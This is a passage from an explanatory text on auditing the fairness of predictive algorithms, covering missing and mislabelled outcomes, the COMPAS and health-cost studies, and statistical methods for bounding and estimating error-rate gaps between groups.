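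The PPV and the NPV are each calculated from both reoffenders and other people, so removing only reoffenders changes both. The correction removed 623 reoffenders from the flagged column, which made flags look less reliable, and 375 from the unflagged column, which made the absence of a flag look more reliable. Since the error rates barely changed, these shifts follow from the earlier odds formula. Removing 31% of the reoffenders lowers the base-rate odds by 31%, and the odds that a flag is correct fall by the same proportion, from 1.59 to 1.10.

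Barenstein repeated the analysis by race. Neither group's FPR changed, and neither FNR moved by much more than a point, so ProPublica's main charge stands. The PPV fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which widened the gap from about 4 points to 6. Northpointe had relied on that gap being small, and had reanalysed the same files without noticing the error. COMPAS also no longer appears to underpredict reoffending by white defendants, since in the corrected data it flagged about 32% of them and 30% reoffended.

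Testers sometimes sample by outcome on purpose. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches the Police National Database, it chose how many searches would have a correct match to find. Such a test can estimate the TPR and the FPR, but the share of returned matches that were correct would reflect that choice.

### How far wrong a rate can be

Judges, doctors and loan officers usually act on evidence that the auditor never sees, so their decisions fit neither of the simple patterns. The auditor can still calculate the worst case. Suppose a group of 800 people has the following records.

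| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative | No recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 240 | 100 |

Among people with recorded outcomes, the TPR is 120 / 180, or 67%. It would be lowest if all 200 flagged people without outcomes were negatives and all 100 unflagged ones were positives, and highest if the reverse were true:

lowest TPR = 120 / (120 + 60 + 100) = 43%

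highest TPR = (120 + 200) / (120 + 200 + 60) = 84%.

If a second group had the same counts, the apparent gap would be zero, but the true gap could be as large as 41 points in either direction. The PPV appears to be 60% but could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Collecting more records in the same way would not narrow these ranges, because the share of people without recorded outcomes would stay the same.

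Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider whether an alternative algorithm could be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in the share flagged. The question matters in American employment law, which can forbid a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer as well. The gap in the share flagged can be calculated without outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain.

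Liu, Molinari and Velez assume that the current algorithm is right about everyone whose outcome is missing, which is the hardest case for any challenger. Suppose that, in each group, a challenger changes the predictions for 100 people with recorded outcomes, correcting 70 mistakes and introducing 30. It also changes the predictions for 25 people without recorded outcomes. At worst, all 25 changes are new mistakes, so the challenger still makes at least 15 fewer mistakes in each group. They proved that if no single challenger passes this test, there is some way of filling in the missing outcomes under which the current algorithm can't be improved on. If one passes, their method finds the challenger with the largest guaranteed improvement. They have yet to apply the method to real data, and it doesn't show whether error rates differ between groups.

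### Filling in or reweighting the missing outcomes

To get a single figure instead of a range, the auditor has to assume something about the people without outcomes. Imputation means predicting their outcomes from those of similar people. Among people with outcomes in the example, 60% of the flagged and 20% of the unflagged were positives. Applying these shares to the people without outcomes adds 120 flagged and 20 unflagged positives, which raises the TPR from 67% to 240 / 320, or 75%.

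A real imputation would use more features than the prediction, but it would still assume selection on observables, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, the outcome is unrelated to whether it was recorded. The assumption fails when loan officers can spot reliable borrowers in an interview, because the applicants they accept repay more often than rejected applicants with the same recorded features would have.

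Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how imputation errors distort each fairness measure. The estimated TPR equals the true TPR multiplied by the actual number of positives and divided by the number after imputation. Suppose a bank lends to 400 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In each group, 300 of the borrowers repay and 200 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the true TPR is 300 / 500, or 60%. If only 100 of the rejected applicants in one group are imputed as repayers, but 300 in the other, the estimated TPRs are 75% and 50%. The estimates differ by 25 points although the true rates are equal, and errors in the opposite direction could hide a real gap.

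Reweighting uses only the recorded outcomes but counts some people more than others. If a quarter of applicants with a certain kind of credit record got loans, each of those borrowers counts as four people. In the next example, a new score flags applicants as likely to repay, and the bank had lent to 80% of applicants with long credit records and 20% of those with short ones.

| | Long records | Short records | Both |
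|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Would repay and flagged | 720 | 200 | 920 |
| Got a loan and repaid | 640 | 100 | 740 |
| Got a loan, repaid and flagged | 576 | 40 | 616 |

The true TPR is 920 / 1,300, or 71%, but among borrowers it is 616 / 740, or 83%. Dividing the first column of borrowers by 0.8 and the second by 0.2 recovers the true counts, and so the true TPR. If one group has more people with short records, the uncorrected figure will overstate the TPR more for that group.

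Reweighting also depends on selection on observables, and it requires everyone to have had some chance of getting a recorded outcome. If the bank never lends to a certain kind of applicant, no weighting can make up for their missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this requirement is unreasonable when the decision-makers are themselves trying to predict the outcome, because some people will look so risky that nobody accepts them. Their proposal, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, is to record a negative outcome for people whom experts consistently reject. This assumes that the experts are right whenever they agree. If they share a prejudice against one group, the method would record negative outcomes for qualified people whom everyone rejected,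 and so leave them out of the TPR's denominator.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine imputation with reweighting and correct for moving a model to a different population. Their method estimates a model's average error at a new hospital before the hospital starts using it. It needs outcomes for only some patients at the original hospital and none at the new one. Combining the two approaches makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either. Besides the two assumptions already mentioned, the method requires that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals and that the hospitals' populations overlap enough.

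They tested the method on American intensive-care records, using one hospital as the source and three with different mixes of age and race as targets. In the first experiment they simulated the outcomes, making older patients both more likely to have a bad outcome and less likely to have it recorded. Their estimates were the least biased at all three target hospitals, while methods that corrected only for missing outcomes or only for the change in population gave biased estimates. In the second experiment, the outcomes came from laboratory tests that doctors had chosen to order. For a blood marker of heart trouble, the uncorrected error rate at the source hospital was well below the new method's estimates for two of the target hospitals. Those estimates could not be checked, because nobody knows what the tests that doctors didn't order would have shown.

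In further simulations, every method became more biased as an unrecorded factor more strongly influenced both who had an outcome on record and what that outcome was. Ulichney and Coston note that selection on observables, the assumption that there is no such factor, can't be checked from the data.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

If chance decides which judge hears a case, differences in leniency between judges can replace that assumption. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 14 reoffend. The auditor takes the lenient judge's 90, all of whom have outcomes on record, and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores. If 9 of the remaining 70 reoffended, using the score would have released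 as many people as the strict judge did, with five fewer reoffenders. It doesn't matter what the judges noticed about the defendants, as long as the two judges' cases were comparable to begin with.

Contraction gives the share of defendants who would be released and reoffend. An error rate also requires the total number of defendants who would reoffend if released, including those whom even the lenient judge detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimate this number by looking at how outcomes change from strict judges to lenient ones and extending the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The following figures are invented.

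| Release rate | Released defendants who reoffend | Released defendants who reoffend and had no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 6% |
| 70% | 18% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 8% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 24% | 10% |

The estimated base rate is 24%, and the FNR is 10 / 24, or 42%. If the algorithm flags 40% of all defendants, then 14% of all defendants are flagged reoffenders and 26% are flagged people who would not reoffend, so the FPR is 26 / 76, or 34%. Repeating the calculation for each race gives the racial gaps in FNR and FPR.

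Arnold and colleagues applied the method to bail decisions in New York City, where judges released 73% of defendants on average. They trained an algorithm without data on race and set it to recommend the same release rate. It recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. This figure averages the gap among defendants who would have reoffended or missed court and the gap among those who would not, weighted by how common each type is. The gap accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in recommendations and came mainly from defendants who would have reoffended or missed court. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), the same three economists used the random assignment of judges to build algorithms that removed this gap and predicted more accurately.

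The weakness of the method is that it has to extrapolate, because no judge releases everyone. The trend could change among the defendants whom even lenient judges detain, who are probably the riskiest. The more defendants the most lenient judges release, the less this matters.

### Random checks

The most dependable remedy is to record outcomes for a random sample of people. In the example with 300 missing outcomes, suppose the auditor checks 50 of the 200 flagged people and finds 25 positives, then checks 50 of the 100 unflagged people and finds 15. Scaling up gives 100 missing positives among the flagged people and 30 among the unflagged, so the estimated TPR is 220 / 310, or 71%. This estimate requires no assumption about why the original outcomes were missing, although a sample this small leaves room for random error.

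A random fraud check takes an investigator's time. In lending and bail, random checks mean making loans that the lender would otherwise have refused, or releasing defendants whom the court would otherwise have detained. Someone has to decide whether the information justifies the resulting defaults or crimes, and a court may be unwilling to release defendants at random.

Valdrighi and colleagues built a milder form of this into their lending method. It imputes the outcomes of rejected applicants and penalises the lender if accepted and rejected applicants become too different, so some uncertain applicants get loans and the method can learn from their outcomes. In the simulation, the true TPR gap was 3 points, compared with 5 for a method that could see every outcome. A version that never lent to the least promising applicants also had a gap of 5 points. Their method was less profitable than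 the methods with gaps of 30 points or more. Each simulated lender started with a resource of 1,000, and theirs ended with 1,246, while the lenders using those methods ended with about 1,630.

### Limits on unobserved differences

Where random checks are impossible, the auditor can assume a limit on how much people with unobserved outcomes differ from similar people with observed outcomes. In the running example, suppose that positives are between 1 and 1.5 times as common among people with unobserved outcomes as among people with observed outcomes and the same prediction. The table compares this assumption with the others.

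| Assumption about people without outcomes | Flagged positives among them | Unflagged positives among them | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base rate as people with outcomes and the same prediction | 120 | 20 | 75% |
| Base rate up to 1.5 times as high | 120 to 180 | 20 to 30 | 73% to 79% |
| None | 0 to 200 | 0 to 100 | 43% to 84% |

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed this approach for the TPR, the FPR and many other measures. The limit can come from a judgement about how different the two sets of people could be, from the random assignment of decision-makers, or from a substitute outcome available for everyone, such as default on a credit card in place of default on a mortgage. The substitute must match the true outcome as often among people without recorded outcomes as among people with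 them.

They applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at an Australian bank. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Some outcomes were missing because the bank had refused the applicants, and others because applicants had turned down its offers, perhaps after finding better ones elsewhere. Assuming that applicants without loans were as likely to default as similar borrowers (selection on observables), a benchmark credit score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the area could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

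Rambachan and colleagues also asked how large the unobserved difference would have to be to overturn a finding about groups. The score's mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. This disparity could disappear only if applicants without loans were up to 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. A banker can more easily judge whether that is plausible than whether the unobserved difference is exactly zero. The area under the ROC curve was almost the same for both groups (0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the other).

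### When the decision changes the outcome

So far, the missing outcomes have been facts that nobody recorded. An untested patient, for example, either has the disease or doesn't. But a detained defendant has no chance to reoffend, and someone without a loan can't default on it. For these people, the outcome has to mean what would have happened under a different decision, which statisticians call a counterfactual outcome. For defendants, the FPR then becomes the share flagged among those who would not reoffend if released.

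The same redefinition may be needed even when the records are complete. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whom a system flags as likely to deteriorate. In each of two groups, the system flags 100 of 200 patients, and without treatment 80 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80 in group one but only 30 of the 80 in group two, where it starts later.

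| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 50 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| PPV from what happened | 20 / 100 = 20% | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| PPV from what would have happened untreated | 80 / 100 = 80% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| TPR from what happened | 20 / 40 = 50% | 50 / 70 = 71% |
| TPR from what would have happened untreated | 80 / 100 = 80% | 80 / 100 = 80% |

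The system predicted equally well for both groups, but group one got better care. Each patient saved by treatment counts as a false positive, so the recorded outcomes make the system look worse for group one.

Decisions can also make predictions look more accurate than they are. If doctors withdraw life support from comatose patients who a system predicts will not recover, nearly all those patients will die, whether or not the prediction was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which studies such predictions after cardiac arrest, separates patients whose outcome is certain from those for whom nobody could observe whether they would have recovered. It applies the usual measures to the first set and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened for the second. Those estimates are imperfect, and if experts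 are too pessimistic about one group, a system that makes the same error will look accurate.

How much a system changes outcomes depends on what people do with its predictions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that deploying a predictive system amounts to a change of policy, so evaluating it means estimating its effect on decisions and their results. They mention a large trial in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool's recommendations for jobseekers. When people do follow a system, it may change the population it later assesses, for example by refusing applicants the loans they need to build a credit record. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that influence both people's outcomes and whose outcomes the institution sees. It describes relying only on accepted people as the naive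 solution.

An auditor who uses counterfactual outcomes also has to choose the alternative decision. Judges can release a defendant outright, set bail or require supervision. Someone who would miss court after outright release but attend under supervision is a positive if the alternative is outright release and a negative if it is supervision, so the same flag can be correct or mistaken depending on the auditor's choice.

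## When the recorded outcome is not the true one

Even with a recorded outcome for everyone, an auditor may calculate the wrong rates because some of the records are inaccurate. How much this distorts a comparison between groups depends on how the errors arise.

- Random recording errors are equally likely for everyone with the same true outcome, as when a clerk ticks the wrong box.
- Group-dependent errors are more common in one group. For example, pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin, and according to the review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, differences in skin characteristics have led to systematic racial bias in their readings.
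- Proxy labels record something other than the outcome of interest. Courts use arrest in place of offending, hospitals use the cost of care in place of health need, and employers use a past manager's rating in place of ability.

When the outcome is yes-or-no, the arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More careful clerks would make fewer recording errors, but even a perfectly kept arrest record would omit offences the police never discovered.

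### From true rates to measured rates

Let r be the share of a group's actual positives whom the records show as positive, and w the share of its actual negatives whom the records wrongly show as positive. Suppose for now that, among people with the same true outcome, recording errors are unrelated to the prediction. The recorded positives are then a mixture of actual positives, whom the system flags at the TPR, and actual negatives, whom it flags at the FPR:

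measured TPR = (p × r × TPR + (1 − p) × w × FPR) / (p × r + (1 − p) × w).

The recorded negatives are a mixture too:

measured FPR = (p × (1 − r) × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × FPR) / (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − w)).

The predictive values change more simply, because recording errors don't affect who has a flag:

measured PPV = r × PPV + w × (1 − PPV)

measured NPV = (1 − w) × NPV + (1 − r) × (1 − NPV).

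Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a base rate of 0.4, a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2. All negatives are recorded correctly, but only 90% of the positives in group one and 50% of those in group two are recorded as positive.

| | True, both groups | Measured, group one | Measured, group two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 400 | 360 | 200 |
| Flagged positives | 240 | 216 | 120 |
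| Negatives | 600 | 640 | 800 |
| Flagged negatives | 120 | 144 | 240 |
| TPR | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 20% | 22.5% | 30% |
| PPV | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| NPV | 75% | 77.5% | 87.5% |

The measured true positive rate is correct in both groups because the recorded positives are a representative sample of all positives. The unrecorded positives are counted as negatives, so those the system flags look like false positives. An auditor would conclude that the system is harsher on group two, although it performs identically for both groups.

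Recording errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true FPR in group one is 28% instead of 20%, and nothing else changes.

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| True FPR | 28% | 20% |
| Measured FPR | 30% | 30% |
| True PPV | 59% | 67% |
| Measured PPV | 53% | 33% |

The gap in the FPR disappears, and the gap in the PPV changes direction.

Which rates are distorted depends on which outcome is recorded incorrectly. The next table assumes that the TPR is higher than the FPR, as it is for any useful system.

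| Recording error | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some positives recorded as negative | correct | too high | too low | too high |
| Some negatives recorded as positive | too low | correct | too high | too low |
| Both | too low | too high | either | either |

Even random recording errors that are equally common in both groups can create a gap in measured TPR if the base rates differ. Suppose the records are wrong for 10% of positives and 10% of negatives in two groups, each with a true TPR of 60% and a true FPR of 20%. If one group has a base rate of 40%, its measured TPR is 54%. If the other has a base rate of 10%, its measured TPR is 40%, or 14 points lower, because half of its recorded positives are actually negatives.

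### When recording depends on the prediction

The TPR in the first example stayed correct only because the records missed flagged and unflagged positives equally often. If they include a share r₁ of flagged positives and a share r₀ of unflagged ones, and still never show a negative as positive, then

measured TPR / (1 − measured TPR) = TPR / (1 − TPR) × r₁ / r₀.

In group two, the records can include half of all positives in several ways.

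| Flagged positives recorded | Unflagged positives recorded | Measured TPR | Measured FPR | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 70% | 20% | 84% | 24% | 47% |
| 30% | 80% | 36% | 36% | 20% |

The middle row shows a realistic pattern for arrests. If officers supervise flagged people more closely, they discover more of those people's offences. The same pattern can arise without any supervision, because people who rarely get caught have short criminal records and therefore low scores. The bottom row, where the system appears no better than chance, could arise if flagged people entered a programme whose staff dealt with minor offences without calling the police.

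Labels can also contain the same mistakes as the system's predictions. An employer might train a hiring system on managers' ratings and then check its predictions against ratings from the same managers. If the managers underrate capable women, the system will learn to do so too, and its errors will look correct when compared with their ratings.

Labels written by a language model carry the same risk. A hospital might use a model to read doctors' notes and record who had a complication, or a website might use one to label abusive comments. If a similar model makes the predictions, both may misread the same dialect or style of note-taking. Suppose that in one group the labelling model repeats half of the predictor's mistakes and makes none of its own. With the true rates from the first example, the measured TPR is 300 / 380, or 79%, and the measured FPR is 60 / 620, or 10%, so the system looks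 much better than it is. If the two models share more mistakes in the group with the higher true error rates, the measured gap between groups will be too small. This can happen even when the model's labels agree closely with human ones overall, since the disagreements may be concentrated in one group.

### Arrests and the COMPAS findings

Arrests may reflect offending less accurately for one race than for another. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor in arrests.

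Fogliato and colleagues asked how many unrecorded reoffenders it would take to change the findings about COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that the police made no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete. All the unrecorded reoffenders in their analysis are therefore white, and their number represents how much more reoffending the police missed among white defendants than among Black defendants.

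In ProPublica's data, Black and white defendants would have equal base rates if 296 white defendants had reoffended without being recorded. The police would then have missed 23% of white reoffenders and no Black ones. The next table applies the bounds from Fogliato and colleagues to this case. The last column assumes that the score flagged unrecorded reoffenders as often as recorded ones.

| | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, possible range | White, same share flagged |
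|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | 4% to 29% | 16% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% | 37% to 60% | 48% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% | 59% to 94% | 77% |

Both error rates would still differ by race, even though the base rates would be equal, so unequal arrest rates don't fully explain the gaps that ProPublica reported. In the last column, the FPR gap grows from 21 points to 29, and the PPV becomes much higher for white defendants. A flag would then understate the risk of white defendants compared with Black ones.

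Fogliato and colleagues also proved that the true gaps in the FPR and the FNR can't both be smaller than the recorded ones, however many white reoffenders the records missed. Counting these people as reoffenders raises the white FPR only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23.5% of them, and lowers the white FNR only if it had flagged more than 52.3%.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race is more fragile. A standard statistical test detected no racial difference in rearrest rates among people with the same score. It would detect a difference if the records had missed 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8. If the records missed at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score, it would take 30, with scores of 6 to 8. These are worst cases, though, and a test result can change when the practical difference is small. Twenty more white reoffenders with a score of 8 would raise the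 white PPV from 59.1% to 61.5%, bringing it closer to the PPV for Black defendants.

The same method can cast doubt on a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated how often white offenders would be rearrested. If the records had missed 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, the score could have been calibrated as a predictor of reoffending.

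### Health-care cost as a measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of a proxy label, compared the proxy with more direct measures of the outcome. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

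Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. As a predictor of cost, the algorithm was nearly calibrated by race. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

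The algorithm could predict cost accurately but misjudge illness because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and worse relationships between Black patients and the health system. An audit that used cost as the outcome would have found almost nothing wrong.

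They then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance. The three new models they trained in the same way on different outcomes are a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

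| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Choosing a different label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

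The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work has questioned how such labels get approved and whether their replacements are accurate. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have accepted cost as a label because it reliably records the care people use. That seems true of checks on the whole population, but comparing cost with illness separately for each race would have revealed the problem.

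Diagnosed conditions are also a proxy, since patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, which studies payments to American health insurers, warns that doctors may underdiagnose illness in racial and ethnic minorities, so its own estimates of disparities are probably too small. Chronic conditions may also be underdiagnosed among Black patients in the hospital study, who had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) despite being sicker.

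### Training a system on wrong labels

When labels are wrong, a developer who trains a system to be fair may equalise a rate across groups in the training data and find that it still differs between them in practice. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out when this happens for a firm that sets each group's threshold to maximise profit subject to one fairness criterion.

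| Error in the training labels | Criteria that still hold for the true outcomes | Criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Demographic parity, equal TPR | Equal FPR |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group labelled qualified | Demographic parity, equal FPR | Equal TPR, in general |

This pattern matches the earlier formulas. If the labels miss some qualified people at random, the people still labelled qualified are representative of all qualified people, so equalising TPR among them also equalises it among all qualified people. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels. Liao and Naghizadeh did not examine predictive parity, but the formula for the measured PPV implies that either error would distort it.

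They tested this on FICO credit scores by treating the recorded repayment rates as true and then lowering them for Black borrowers. With accurate labels, the FPR gap could be kept below 1 point, but with biased labels it reached about 4 points. The gaps in TPR and in the share accepted stayed small. Experiments on income and German credit data mostly agreed, except that in the German data TPR stayed equal despite an error that should have made it unequal.

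Biased labels can do harm even when a fairness criterion still holds. When the labels understated how many Black borrowers would repay, the firm raised its thresholds for both groups, so fewer people got loans. Without any fairness criterion, even fairly mild bias would have led it to reject every Black applicant. The results assume that the labelling errors are unrelated to the score. When Liao and Naghizadeh introduced errors into the features instead, none of the criteria held reliably.

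Adding information can make predictions of the true outcome worse if the label is a proxy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, since each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model trained on arrests will give that person the higher score, because future offences are also more likely to lead to arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, leaving it out makes the model worse at predicting arrests and better at predicting crime. An auditor who compared the two models only on arrests would choose the one that predicts crime less well. If the errors in the label are random and unrelated to anything else, more information generally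 helps.

### What an auditor can do

The simplest approach is sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the rates under a range of plausible assumptions about the errors. In the first example, suppose the auditor knows that the records include 90% of positives in group one but is unsure about group two. Dividing group two's recorded positives by each possible recording rate gives the following results.

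| Share of group two's positives recorded | FPR, group two | FPR gap, two minus one | PPV, group two | PPV gap, two minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | +8 points | 42% | −25 points |
| 60% | 24% | +4 points | 56% | −11 points |
| 50% | 20% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 40% | 12% | −8 points | 83% | +17 points |

The records alone rule out anything below 33%, because group two would then have more flagged positives than flagged people. Above that limit, the auditor needs outside evidence. Fogliato and colleagues suggest studies in which people report their own offences, and research on wrongful arrests and convictions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduced their bounds with a general computer method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make the results dangerously misleading. The table above has this weakness because it assumes that the records miss flagged and unflagged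 positives equally often.

Checking a subsample with a better measure removes the need for that assumption. Suppose the auditor trusts group two's recorded positives and checks some of its recorded negatives. Among the 240 that were flagged, the auditor checks 80 and finds 40 actual positives. Among the 560 that were not flagged, the auditor checks 112 and finds 16. Scaling up gives 120 flagged and 80 unflagged positives that the records missed. The estimated TPR is (120 + 120) / 400, or 60%, and the estimated FPR is 120 / 600, or 20%, both correct. The auditor has to do this separately in each group, and also check some recorded positives if those could be wrong. If a language model wrote the labels, people could judge the sample without seeing the prediction or the model's label.

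Some outcomes have no better measure but may have several imperfect ones. Obermeyer and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing because chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood tests all supported it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method, AEquity, on data from the same health-care problem. The study reports that AEquity needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

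Statistical models can also combine imperfect measures. *COMBO and COMMA* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2025) describes software that treats the true outcome as unobserved and estimates it together with the error rates of one or more recorded outcomes. The method needs no perfectly measured cases, but it assumes that the model has the right form and that the other data are free of error. The estimates alone don't show which of the two categories is the positive one, so the software chooses the labelling under which the records are most accurate. This is sensible for a medical test but would be wrong if the records were worse than guessing.

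None of these methods can detect an error that every available measure shares. If the police overlook an offence, it may be missing from arrest, conviction and prison records alike, so agreement between the three would not show that they are accurate. Nor can these methods establish what the outcome should be. The care programme aimed partly to reduce spending, and future cost was a reasonable thing to predict for that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues' finding of bias depends on the judgement that extra care should go to the sickest patients, and a hospital concerned only with cost could accept all their measurements and still keep the algorithm.

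## Estimating gaps from a limited number of labelled cases

Accurate outcome labels are often slow and expensive to collect. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that labelling one medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, and that a hospital discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and need several clinicians. An auditor may therefore have accurate labels for only a few hundred people. In a sample that small, chance can produce an apparent gap between groups or hide a real one.

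### The denominator in each group

If n independent people make up the denominator of a rate r, the rate's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is √(r(1 − r) / n). For the gap between two groups it is

standard error = √(r₁(1 − r₁) / n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂) / n₂).

The estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95% of repeated samples.

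Suppose an auditor labels a random sample of 2,000 people. A minority makes up 10% of the sample, and the base rate is 10% in both groups. The minority then has 200 members, but its TPR is estimated from only the 20 who are actual positives. With 180 actual positives in the majority and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups, the standard error of the TPR gap is √(0.16 / 20 + 0.16 / 180), or 9.4 percentage points. The table adds the other rates, assuming an FPR of 0.2.

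| Rate | Value in both groups | Minority denominator | Majority denominator | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 20 | 180 | ±18 points |
| FPR | 20% | 180 | 1,620 | ±6 points |
| PPV | 31% | 52 | 468 | ±13 points |
| NPV | 97% | 148 | 1,332 | ±3 points |

Nearly all the uncertainty about the TPR gap comes from the 20 minority positives. Unlimited labels for the majority would narrow the interval only to ±17.5 points, whereas labelling 1,000 people from each group would narrow it to ±11. Halving an interval takes about four times as many labels.

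The COMPAS sample had 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, so the 21-point FPR gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The PPV gap is 3.8 points, plus or minus 3.9, so the data are just compatible with no gap. These intervals cover only chance error, and missing or wrong outcomes can add more. When Barenstein removed the reoffenders whom ProPublica had kept by mistake, the PPV gap grew by about 2 points.

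The formula fails when counts are small or rates are close to 0 or 1. If the system flagged all 20 minority positives, the estimated TPR would be 100%, with a standard error of zero. But a system with a true TPR of 86% would flag all 20 about one time in twenty. Wilson's interval, a common alternative, gives 84% to 100%. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. In the British test of live face recognition, seven false alerts came from three people, so they carried less information than seven alerts from seven people.

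The PPV's denominator is the number of people flagged, which depends on the system as well as the sample. An auditor can decide to collect 200 actual positives from each group, but can't know before running the system how many people it will flag. If a developer raises the threshold until the system flags 2% of people, the minority's PPV in this example will be calculated from about four people.

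### False alarms and false reassurance

When there are many groups, auditors often report the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Noise makes this gap too large on average, because chance has probably raised the highest estimate and lowered the lowest. Suppose twelve groups each have 50 actual positives and a true TPR of 80%. The gap between their highest and lowest estimates will average about 18 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

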